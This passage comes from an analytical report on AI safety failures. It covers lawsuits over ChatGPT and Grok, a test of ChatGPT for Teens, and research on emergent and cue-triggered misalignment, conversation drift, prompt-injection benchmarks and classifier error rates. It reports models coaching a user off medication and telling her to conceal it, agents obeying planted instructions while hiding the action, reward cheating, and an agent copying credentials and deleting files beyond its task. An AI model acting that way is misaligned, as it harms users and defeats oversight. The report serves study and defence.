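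In October 2025 the family added a different claim, that OpenAI had relaxed the written rules. Ostrovsky (2025) reports that this changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's law firm, ChatGPT originally had to refuse to discuss self-harm. The complaint describes two changes:

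- On 8 May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI told the model to give such users "a space" to feel heard and not to change or quit the conversation.
- On 12 February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

The lawyers add that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing fits their theory, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might also have written more under the old rules. Publishing a new rule also doesn't change a model at once, because the developer still has to train or instruct the model to follow it. OpenAI could test the claim by checking whether its other users' conversations about self-harm grew longer after it published the new rule.

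The rule change also cannot explain everything in the complaint. The lawyers themselves say the new wording still barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. It may have allowed ChatGPT to stay in the conversation, but not to give practical help with a method. If ChatGPT gave such help, it broke the rule, and another safeguard should have caught it.

OpenAI confirmed that the chat logs were genuine but said they lacked the full context, according to Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025). In its formal answer that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Those referrals are compatible with the family's account, since a model can mention a helpline many times and still give a dangerous answer in between.

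In early 2026 the court joined this case with others against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the order, which sets out how the court will handle the twelve cases but makes no finding about what ChatGPT did.

### Long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, then give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was.

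This describes a check that runs but fails to detect harmful content, whereas the Raines allege an overly permissive rule and an ignored warning. All three could be true. A better detector would not have helped if the existing one had already flagged 23 messages with over 90% confidence.

The same statement also described what followed a detection. Users who seemed to be planning to harm others went to a small team of human reviewers, who could ban accounts or contact the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, and it described no comparable team for them. It has since made several changes:

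- In September 2025 it introduced parental controls with alerts, and it began sending conversations that show acute distress to a reasoning model.
- In October it released the update that it had prepared with mental health experts. The model's measured compliance in conversations about suicide rose from 77% to 91%, according to City AM's *ChatGPT*, and The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim of more than 95% reliability in longer conversations.
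- In May 2026 it began offering Trusted Contact, which lets adults name someone whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk (OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026)).
- The same month it announced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", but does not give the starting rate. If this is a relative increase, the starting rate was at most about 67%, since anything higher would have risen past 100%. That is far below the 95% from October. The new tests were presumably much harder, because OpenAI designed them around cases in which the danger emerged slowly. Reliability percentages like these mean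 little without details of the test used.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a summary could make ChatGPT treat somebody as suicidal for a while, or hide an important warning. OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time and found no loss of quality in ordinary chats. OpenAI made all these measurements itself. Its expert raters agreed with each other on 71 to 77% of the answers in the October evaluation, according to The Star (2025), so a small gain may partly reflect who did the rating.

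### The suit over Bowen Wan's death

A second case involves Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had had epilepsy since she was 14 and took lamotrigine to prevent seizures. Late in 2025 she learned that she was losing her job, and she feared that the drug affected her speech and would hurt her chances of finding another one. She died on 12 February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October.

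They allege that GPT-4o wrote a schedule that took her from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days, without a doctor's approval. It allegedly also advised her not to mention the reduction at an appointment and praised her for declining a blood test that could have revealed it. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) cites a *New York Times* review of more than 270,000 messages, which found that she expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times and that ChatGPT told her not to worry.

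IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The level of lamotrigine in her blood was about a fifth of the lowest therapeutic value. That supports the claim that she had stopped taking it, but such deaths also happen to people who take their medicine. Her neurologist told the *Times* that he would not have considered taking her off the drug. The examiner did not rule on ChatGPT's part in her decision. No court had ruled on the family's claims, according to EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice*.

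The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI's written rules permitted the harm. The company's Model Spec bans reproducing copyrighted text and doesn't let users override the ban, but it gives lower authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. The lawyers say OpenAI knew how to build the guardrail she needed because it had already built one to protect publishers.

The safeguards may also have had a coverage gap. One that looks for suicidal intent is unlikely to flag someone who wants to think more clearly and find work. She was asking about doses, side effects and appointments, as many people do. The danger came from the combination of her diagnosis, the speed of the reduction and the symptoms she described, which a check on single messages would probably miss.

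OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking". It said that she had used an older version of ChatGPT, that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help, and that ChatGPT does not replace medical care. This response does not address whether the product was safe in January. The family adds that OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 was safer in conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance, yet kept offering GPT-4o until 13 February, the day after she died. Safety improvements made only to the newest model don't reach people who keep using an old one, and those may include the people most attached to it.

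### Grok's image edits

In the Grok case of early 2026, the gap was easier to see because xAI closed it in stages. Around the turn of the year, X users replied to photographs of women, and in some cases children, with requests for Grok to undress them. xAI's usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children, but Grok edited ordinary photographs to show people in bikinis or transparent clothing and posted the results publicly.

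On 9 January, X first limited image generation and editing through the @grok account to paying subscribers, who could still make the same edits. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, citing reports of undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. Two days later, X said it had stopped the account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks before deploying Grok's functions in the EU.

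Each restriction applied only to particular ways of reaching the model. Grok was also available in its own app and on its own website, where a rule for only the @grok account had no effect. Britain's Online Safety Act had a similar limit. Ofcom later said it could not investigate images made in the standalone Grok service because of how the Act applies to chatbots. The pharmacy would make the same mistake if it stopped its website assistant from discussing a drug but did not restrict the phone line that uses the same model.

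The regulators' notices are useful mainly because they establish dates and the scope of the investigations. Opening an investigation does not mean that a regulator has found that a company broke the law.

### A test of ChatGPT for Teens

Outside testers can look for gaps before anyone sues. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, prompts and classifiers for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested it and rated it an "unacceptable risk". The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the non-profit's Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the test, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

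The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch and half after it, from accounts registered to invented teenagers. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline or a referral to a doctor. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes five main failures:

| Safeguard | Result | Kind of gap |
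|---|---|---|
| Parental alerts | No alert from more than a dozen new accounts, in sessions of up to an hour | Disputed |
| Crisis referrals | No resource in 26% of the answers that needed one | The check misses |
| Age prediction | Accounts registered to 19-year-olds never moved to teen mode | Detected, but nothing follows |
| Limits on friend-like talk | ChatGPT still professed feelings and preferences | The model breaks the written rule |
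| Study mode | Teenagers can choose "Show me the answer" or delete a prefix to leave the mode | The design permits it |

In the age test, testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT acknowledged in its answers that the user was 13, but the component that chooses the settings never switched on the teen protections. Seven days may be too short for a system that also considers how long an account has existed, though a parent would probably expect a stated age of 13 to be enough to trigger the protections.

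OpenAI's reply focused on the alerts. It told Marketplace that most of the testing may have begun and ended before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). It had told Common Sense Media that a parent's account and a teenager's must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. Common Sense Media answered that some, but not all, of its accounts fell within those three hours, according to IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026).

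Readers cannot settle this without knowing how many accounts were in each group. If six accounts had been linked for long enough, for example, the absence of alerts would still be compatible with a true alert rate of up to about 39% ($0.61^6 \approx 0.05$). That would be a poor rate for explicit talk of suicide, but it is a different fault from alerts that never work on new accounts.

Common Sense Media did receive four alerts in its wider testing, all from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and inferred that alerts depend on accumulated history. But those accounts had presumably also been linked for much longer, which could also explain the alerts. A better test would be to link new accounts, wait a day and then begin the conversations.

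Even if OpenAI is right about the three hours, a parent who linked an account during a crisis would not have known about the delay, because OpenAI added it to its help page only after the test. Its objection also does not affect the other four failures, because crisis referrals, age prediction, friendly language and the study prefix do not depend on how long a parent's account has been linked.

Among the 201 prompts that called for help, the share of answers with any crisis resource fell from 77% before the launch to 74% after it, a difference of about six answers that could easily be chance. The share naming a helpline fell from 33% to 23%. This is probably a real decline, since it is about 2.2 times the standard error if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. For depression prompts, that share fell from 63% to 3%. The teen settings did not necessarily cause these changes,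 because the two tests took place weeks apart and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between.

Other protections worked. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay. When a tester posing as a girl with an eating disorder asked for a minimum calorie target, it declined to give one and told her to see a doctor. It advised involving a trusted adult in 94% of the cases where help was needed, up from 87%.

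### What stricter checks cost

Common Sense Media also found that ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which called for one. For depression, it gave them too rarely. Lowering the threshold for every topic would reduce the missed cases of depression but increase the unnecessary referrals, and a teenager who sees a helpline under every answer may stop reading it.

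Blocking a legitimate question does more damage than showing an unnecessary helpline. A strict filter for sexual content can block a teenager's question about emergency contraception, and a strict filter for self-harm can block a man who survived a suicide attempt from asking how to tell his sister. The old refusal rule that the Raines' lawyers defend would have kept ChatGPT from discussing methods with Adam, but it would also have turned away people who wanted to talk and had nobody else awake at night. OpenAI had a defensible reason to let the model continue those conversations, whatever a court decides about how it did so.

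The Wan family's proposal has the same difficulty. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. If a ban on prescription guidance wrongly blocked 1% of them, it would turn away more than 3 million people a week, including some who want to know what to do after a missed dose. A narrower rule might let ChatGPT explain a drug's risks and side effects but forbid it to write a schedule for stopping a drug that is dangerous to stop quickly. That rule would have covered the plan described in the complaint, but a determined user might still work out a schedule by asking a series of general questions.

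The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. In the earlier example, the classifier flags about 9,855 conversations, most of them harmless. Adding a helpline to all of them takes little effort. Having a person review each one for five minutes would take about 820 hours and expose thousands of private conversations to a stranger. Shelby Rowe, a suicide-prevention expert, raised this privacy concern about human moderation, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. Alerting the family every time would send about 9,000 false warnings.

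Even a correct alert can do harm. One of the fictional teenagers in Common Sense Media's test lives with an abusive father and tells ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. By the test's standard, ChatGPT failed by not sending an alert, but sending one might have been worse for her. People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that reports them. Sophie Rottenberg, who took her own life at 29 in early 2025, had hidden the depth of her distress from her family and therapist but discussed it at length with ChatGPT, according to her mother. An alert might have saved her, but if she had expected one, she might have told nobody.

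Companies and courts also disagree about who has to act on a warning. In November 2026, OpenAI argued in suits over a mass shooting in Canada that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The duty would give companies a reason to act on what they detect, but it could also encourage them to report too much or to detect less.

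### How legal records distort the picture

Lawsuits can reveal evidence that companies would not publish. The Raines found more than 3,000 pages of chats on their son's phone, and the Wan case relies on an even larger record. Such transcripts can show how a conversation changed over months. A court can also order a company to hand over internal messages, risk scores and test results. These show what its staff knew, which is essential for telling an unnoticed fault from a risk the company accepted.

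But a complaint is one side's selection from this material. Plaintiffs have reason to quote the worst answers and leave out the helpline numbers between them, while the company has the opposite incentive. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because early filings often omit relevant circumstances. The request is self-serving but reasonable. Many cases also end in a settlement, and outsiders may then never see the full record or a finding.

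The number of lawsuits can also mislead. Arizona's suit of 14 October 2026 was one of eight that American states brought against OpenAI that day, all accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The suits are therefore closer to a single investigation than to eight independent ones.

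Courts mostly see severe harm, because few people sue over minor harm. Of the eight cases described in the motion to combine the ChatGPT suits, five concern deaths. People also rarely sue when a safeguard worked or when an unnecessary refusal left them without help. A company that designed its guardrails from court records alone would therefore find plenty of evidence for making them stricter and very little about the people whom stricter guardrails turn away.

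## Controlled experiments: reproducing drift, hijacked tools and missed content

OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 could not show which change had made ChatGPT flatter people. An experimenter can isolate a cause by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. To test whether wrong answers in training affect a model's behaviour on other subjects, researchers can train two copies on the same questions, one with right answers and one with wrong ones, and give both the same test. If only the second copy misbehaves, the wrong answers are responsible, since both copies went through the same amount of training. But the experimenter also chooses the model, the test questions and the definition of misbehaviour, and all three may differ from those of a product in use.

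### Narrow training that changes behaviour elsewhere

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Copies trained on secure code did not give such answers. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

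Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. Training on any set of wrong answers made the model misbehave in a test of 44 questions, while training on the correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for instance, the model suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money.

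Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd ones. This matters for a business like the invented pharmacy, which might fine-tune a model on old customer chats, because reviewers are most likely to miss subtle errors. However, the test detected misbehaviour only when a large share of the training data was bad, about 25% for wrong health answers and 75% for insecure code.

The same researchers also used reinforcement learning, which is closer to what OpenAI did in the April 2025 update. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in four fields, and it became misaligned in many of them. A reward is a single number, so the model had no examples of bad behaviour to copy. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result, in which misalignment rose in the runs where the model learned to cheat on its reward and stayed flat in the rest. This evidence is weaker because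 the runs were not randomly assigned to the two groups, which may have differed in other ways. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on coding problems, they found more deception but no broad misalignment.

### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the original result in GPT-4o and then tried to reproduce it in 12 open models. They trained each model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, and compared 720 sentence completions from each trained copy. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three other models did so in only one run.

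That size threshold probably applies only to insecure code. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after a different kind of narrow training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates of 17% to 35% for four open models on three other datasets. Mixing in ordinary data lowers the rates. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was everyday chat, and only one of six small models showed a significant effect.

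Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. On average, the last copy without significant misalignment had already learned 93% of the coding task. A developer could therefore stop training early and lose little coding ability, but would need to test unrelated behaviour throughout the run to know when to stop. A copy with no significant misalignment in 720 completions could still produce misaligned responses at a low rate, which would matter across millions of conversations.

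### Bad habits that standard tests miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed bad training data with good data, as would normally happen if a few bad examples slipped into a developer's training set. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. In another, 20% of the data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful chat. They then asked the usual test questions, with and without a cue that resembled the bad data:

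| Bad data in the mix | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes | 0% (a bored user on a road trip) | 8.7% (a bored user on a fishing trip) |
| Insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% (answers in a code template) |

Both models would have passed a launch test that didn't include the cue. If the pharmacy's training data contained wrong doses for children, its assistant might do well on every general test but give bad advice mainly to parents.

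The same experiments cast doubt on retraining with good examples, a popular remedy for misalignment. Wang and colleagues had found that 35 short training steps on correct code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But Dubiński and colleagues retrained a misaligned model on up to 10,000 good examples, and it still misbehaved when a question contained cues from the code data. Retraining may therefore leave some misalignment that developers miss when they test whether the repair worked.

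### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues explain the effect through *personas*, the kinds of character a model learns to imitate during its initial broad training on text. On this view, training on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, along with that character's other habits. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers. Misalignment fell when the researchers turned the feature down in the misaligned copies. Because they changed the feature directly, this is good evidence that it influences the behaviour.

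Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, and found that the closest questions drew the worst answers after the harmful training. The correlation between distance and bad behaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found no single direction of misalignment that carried over from one misaligned model to another. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in scores after the harmful training from how the model represented the questions beforehand.

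These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Distance could determine which questions go wrong, while something like a persona determines what the wrong answers look like. The real disagreement is whether the same internal feature is at work in models with different training data. (Other researchers explain the effect without any persona, for instance as training that spills over between neighbouring features, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).)

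The two accounts suggest different precautions. If closeness matters most, a developer should first test questions near the new training data. Doing so would also have exposed the fishing-trip problem. If personas matter most, the developer can monitor the feature. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the feature's activity rose when only 5% of the data was bad, while the ordinary test still showed no misalignment.

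### What a misalignment rate measures

The percentages in these studies depend heavily on the test. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the best-known rate from the original study, 20%, came from eight questions that its researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Harmless data can also produce rates of that size. In *Position* (2026), the usual kind of AI judge rated 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned when the model had been trained on aesthetic preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more. Either ordinary fine-tuning causes a little misalignment, or the judges count some odd but harmless answers as misaligned. Either way, a rate of 5% is weak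 evidence that a particular dataset is harmful unless a copy of the model trained on good answers scores much lower.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. It compares each fine-tuned model with the original and, for 12 of its 13 datasets, with a copy trained on good answers to the same prompts. It also removes test items on the subject of the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice will give more of it. The 3,202 items cover eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice. Across eight open models, the copies trained on good answers showed almost no effect, which suggests that the test questions do not cause the misbehaviour. Models with the same overall rate often differed in what they did wrong, so the pharmacy could not tell from a single score whether to worry about insults or doses. The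 researchers trained each model only once per dataset, which is a weakness because three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models changed category between runs.

### Accuracy lost over a conversation

A model can also get worse within a single conversation, while its weights and instructions stay the same. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 tasks and split each instruction into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. For comparison, the model received the original instruction in one message, or all the pieces together in one message. The researchers ran every version ten times on 15 models. These are the average scores of GPT-4.1 on four of the six kinds of task:

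| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |

Splitting the text by itself lowered scores only slightly (middle column), but spreading the pieces over several messages lowered them by 39% on average across all models and tasks.

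To find out whether the models had lost ability or consistency, Laban and Hayashi compared the ten runs of each task. They call the 90th percentile of the scores the model's *aptitude*, and the gap between its good and bad runs its *unreliability*:

$$U = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still solve the task, but the result depended much more on chance. Setting the temperature to zero for both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points for GPT-4o.

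The main reason seems to be that models answer too early. They fill in missing details with assumptions and then build on their own first attempt. At the pharmacy, a customer might ask for a painkiller, then mention her blood pressure tablets in a second message and her kidney disease in a third. If the assistant recommended ibuprofen straight away, it may then adjust the dose when it should withdraw the advice. Repeating all the information in a last message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59 to 77, but it scored 93 when given the full original instruction at the start. Starting a new conversation with all the facts in one message should therefore work better than correcting the old one.

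*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models perform worse in multi-turn conversations because they misunderstand what the user wants, not because they have become less capable. It reports a method that reduces the loss considerably. The argument fits the small fall in aptitude, but the harm to a customer who gets the wrong painkiller is the same under either explanation.

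### Safety weakened over a conversation

None of those tasks involved a harmful request, so the 39% does not show whether safeguards weaken. Other experiments measure that directly, with mixed results. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that models gave fewer safe responses as a user repeated the same harmful request. It also cautions that the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's own earlier replies all grow together, so the test cannot show that length alone caused the decline.

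A conversation's length probably isn't enough by itself to cause drift. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), safety scores stayed stable over several turns. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses real ChatGPT conversations in which the first reply broke no requirement but a later one did. These conversations show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not how often, because the researchers selected conversations in which it had happened.

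Researchers at Anthropic and Oxford looked at which subjects cause trouble. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, worked with three open models in several steps:

1. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and recorded its internal activity.
2. They subtracted the average activity for these characters from the activity during normal answers. The result is a direction, the "Assistant Axis", along which they could measure how closely a model was keeping to its usual role.
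3. They had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects.

The models stayed close to their usual role during coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI, though no one was trying to trick them. The researchers call this *persona drift*.

In a separate experiment, the researchers had the model play a role in the first turn, then asked it a harmful question. The further the model had moved along the axis from its usual role, the more often it gave a harmful answer. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. The particular role also matters. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the usual role, but the model gave more harmful answers when playing the demon.

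"Drift" may be a slightly misleading word for this. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous answer. So the model may be reacting afresh to each message, and a person in distress keeps sending the kind of message that moves it. If so, recognising those messages would help more than limiting the length of conversations.

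Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy, which limits how far the activity can move. If $h$ is the model's internal activity at some layer, $v$ the axis and $\tau$ the lowest permitted position, the software replaces $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Suppose $v$ has length 1 and the limit is 5. The limit raises activity at position 3 to 5 and leaves activity at position 7 unchanged. In two of the models, the limit cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. There is much less evidence that it helps people in distress. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, and the limit mitigated this. The pharmacy could use the method only if it ran its own model, because a company that uses a model through an API normally can't access the model's internal activity.

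### Agents that read planted instructions

Researchers testing prompt injection in agents need to measure both whether the agent finishes the user's task and whether it carries out the planted goal. An agent can do both, for example by ordering a customer's refill and also sending her address to a stranger. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes how two widely used benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, keep the user's task separate from the planted goal. A third benchmark, WASP, distinguishes an agent that starts on the planted goal from one that completes it.

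*INFUSE* (2026) compares 18 models on 40 technical tasks with and without planted text, so any consistent fall in task success must come from that text. It also separates text already in a file from text that appears while the agent works, such as an error message, because agents may trust output from their own commands more. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests a narrower case, in which the only authorisation for an action on a computer network is in an untrusted document. At the pharmacy, that document could be a supplier's delivery note claiming that the manager has already approved a larger order.

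*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the largest set of rates, from a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. Model family and training methods explained these differences better than general ability did, so the most capable model is not necessarily the most resistant.

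These rates are hard to apply to a real business. The competitors were motivated and could see the whole conversation, while someone e-mailing a pharmacy cannot see it, so a typical attempt would probably succeed less often. But an outsider can try repeatedly. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63$).

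Comparing models also doesn't show how much it would help to narrow an agent's permissions. To estimate the effect, suppose the pharmacy's agent handles 1,000 requests that contain planted text. It completes 900 of the customers' tasks and obeys the planted text 30 times. Half of the planted goals and 5% of the customers' tasks need the refund tool.

| Permissions | Customers' tasks completed | Harmful actions completed |
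|---|---|---|
| All tools | 900 | 30 |
| No refund tool | 855 | 15 |
| Staff approve refunds and stop 80% of the bad ones | 900 | 18 |

Removing the tool halves the harm but means 45 fewer tasks are completed. Requiring approval keeps those tasks and prevents almost as much harm, though customers wait longer. The table is based on the assumption that the agent doesn't find another route, which is optimistic given that GPT-5.6 Sol copied stored credentials to keep a job running. The pharmacy could measure the real effect by running the same tasks with wide and narrow permissions, each with and without planted text.

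### How well classifiers cover ordinary use

Researchers usually describe a classifier by its *recall* (the share of harmful items it catches) and its *false positive rate* (the share of harmless items it flags). *BabelSafe* (2026) compares 11 classifiers in many languages. Because a classifier that flags nothing has no false positives, the paper highlights a low false positive rate only for classifiers that catch at least half the harmful items.

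Many papers combine the two kinds of error in one score, called F1. If $TP$ is the number of harmful items caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of harmful items missed, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

A classifier's F1 score depends on how common harmful messages are in the test. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a test with 1,000 of each, its F1 is 0.92. On a million real messages, 1,000 of them harmful, the same classifier raises about 50,000 false alarms and its F1 is 0.03. The pharmacy should therefore ask a supplier for the two error rates and use them to estimate the F1 and the number of false alarms for its own traffic.

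The evidence on languages is mixed, partly because much of it comes from developers describing their own classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a classifier that scores well in English can do much worse in other languages if its developers never trained it on them. *CREST* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid this problem, and reports that its classifier does nearly as well in low-resource languages it was not trained on as in those it was. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), human annotators' judgments took precedence over an AI judge's. Safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English, but the gap varied with the type of harm.

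Average results across widely spoken languages may be a poor guide to results in a less common one. *AfriGuard* (2026) tests both classifiers and general models with the same scenarios in English and ten African languages. Because only the language changes, differences in the results are harder to attribute to differences in question difficulty.

Language can also cause false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a shortcut in which a classifier gives text a higher danger score for being in a non-Latin script, whatever the text means. A customer who asks about cough syrup in Amharic might be refused an answer that an English speaker would get. Testing such a classifier only on harmful messages would make it look better than it is, because it flags them for their script rather than their meaning.

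Labeling errors in a benchmark can also distort the results. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues that a common English benchmark labels many harmless items as unsafe. If 100 of 1,000 "unsafe" items are really harmless, a perfect classifier appears to miss 10% of the unsafe items. Correcting such labels is reasonable, but a developer who does so also raises its own score, so it should let others check the changes.

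Results for languages don't carry over to long messages, recordings or photographs, because different parts of the system can fail on these inputs. A speech recogniser may drop the word "not", or a classifier may read only the beginning of a long message. The pharmacy could test these cases in the same paired way, by placing one dangerous question and one harmless look-alike at the start, middle and end of a long message, then repeating both as a recording and a photograph.

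When harmless and harmful requests look alike, asking the user a follow-up question may work better than lowering the threshold. In *Useless but Safe?*, letting users explain a harmless purpose raised the average usefulness score from 1.72 to 2.56, with only a small increase in harmfulness. A man who asks how much of a sedative is dangerous may be caring for his mother. The pharmacy can ask him why he wants to know, although someone with harmful intentions can give the same answer.

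### Matching the experiments to real incidents

Some experiments reproduce part of a documented failure, but none recreates a whole incident:

| Documented failure | Nearest experiment | Match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 | Rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers | Partial. A narrow reward changed general behaviour, but the researchers made the reward bad on purpose |
| Goblins outside the "Nerdy" personality | Mixed data with cues, by Dubiński and colleagues | Poor. The goblins spread beyond their prompt, while these habits mostly stayed near their cue |
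| ChatGPT's weaker safeguards in long conversations | The simulated user in distress, by Lu and colleagues | Good for the behaviour, but with other models and no real user |
| EchoLeak | Benchmarks of planted instructions | Good for the hijacked model. The route out of Microsoft's software needs a separate test |
| Deletions at Replit and by GPT-5.6 Sol | None of these | No outsider had planted anything |
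| Grok's image edits | Classifier tests | Poor. xAI's restrictions did not cover every way of reaching the model, and a test of accuracy doesn't reveal that |

The goblin row fits the theory least well. Developers would like to know whether an unwanted behavior will stay tied to its cue or spread beyond it, and the evidence so far includes cases of both.

The deletions show a gap in what researchers measure. An agent could resist every planted instruction and still empty a user's home folder by making a mistake in the task it was given. To reproduce that failure, an experimenter would have to give agents ordinary clean-up jobs on realistic copies of people's machines and count the files they wrongly deleted.

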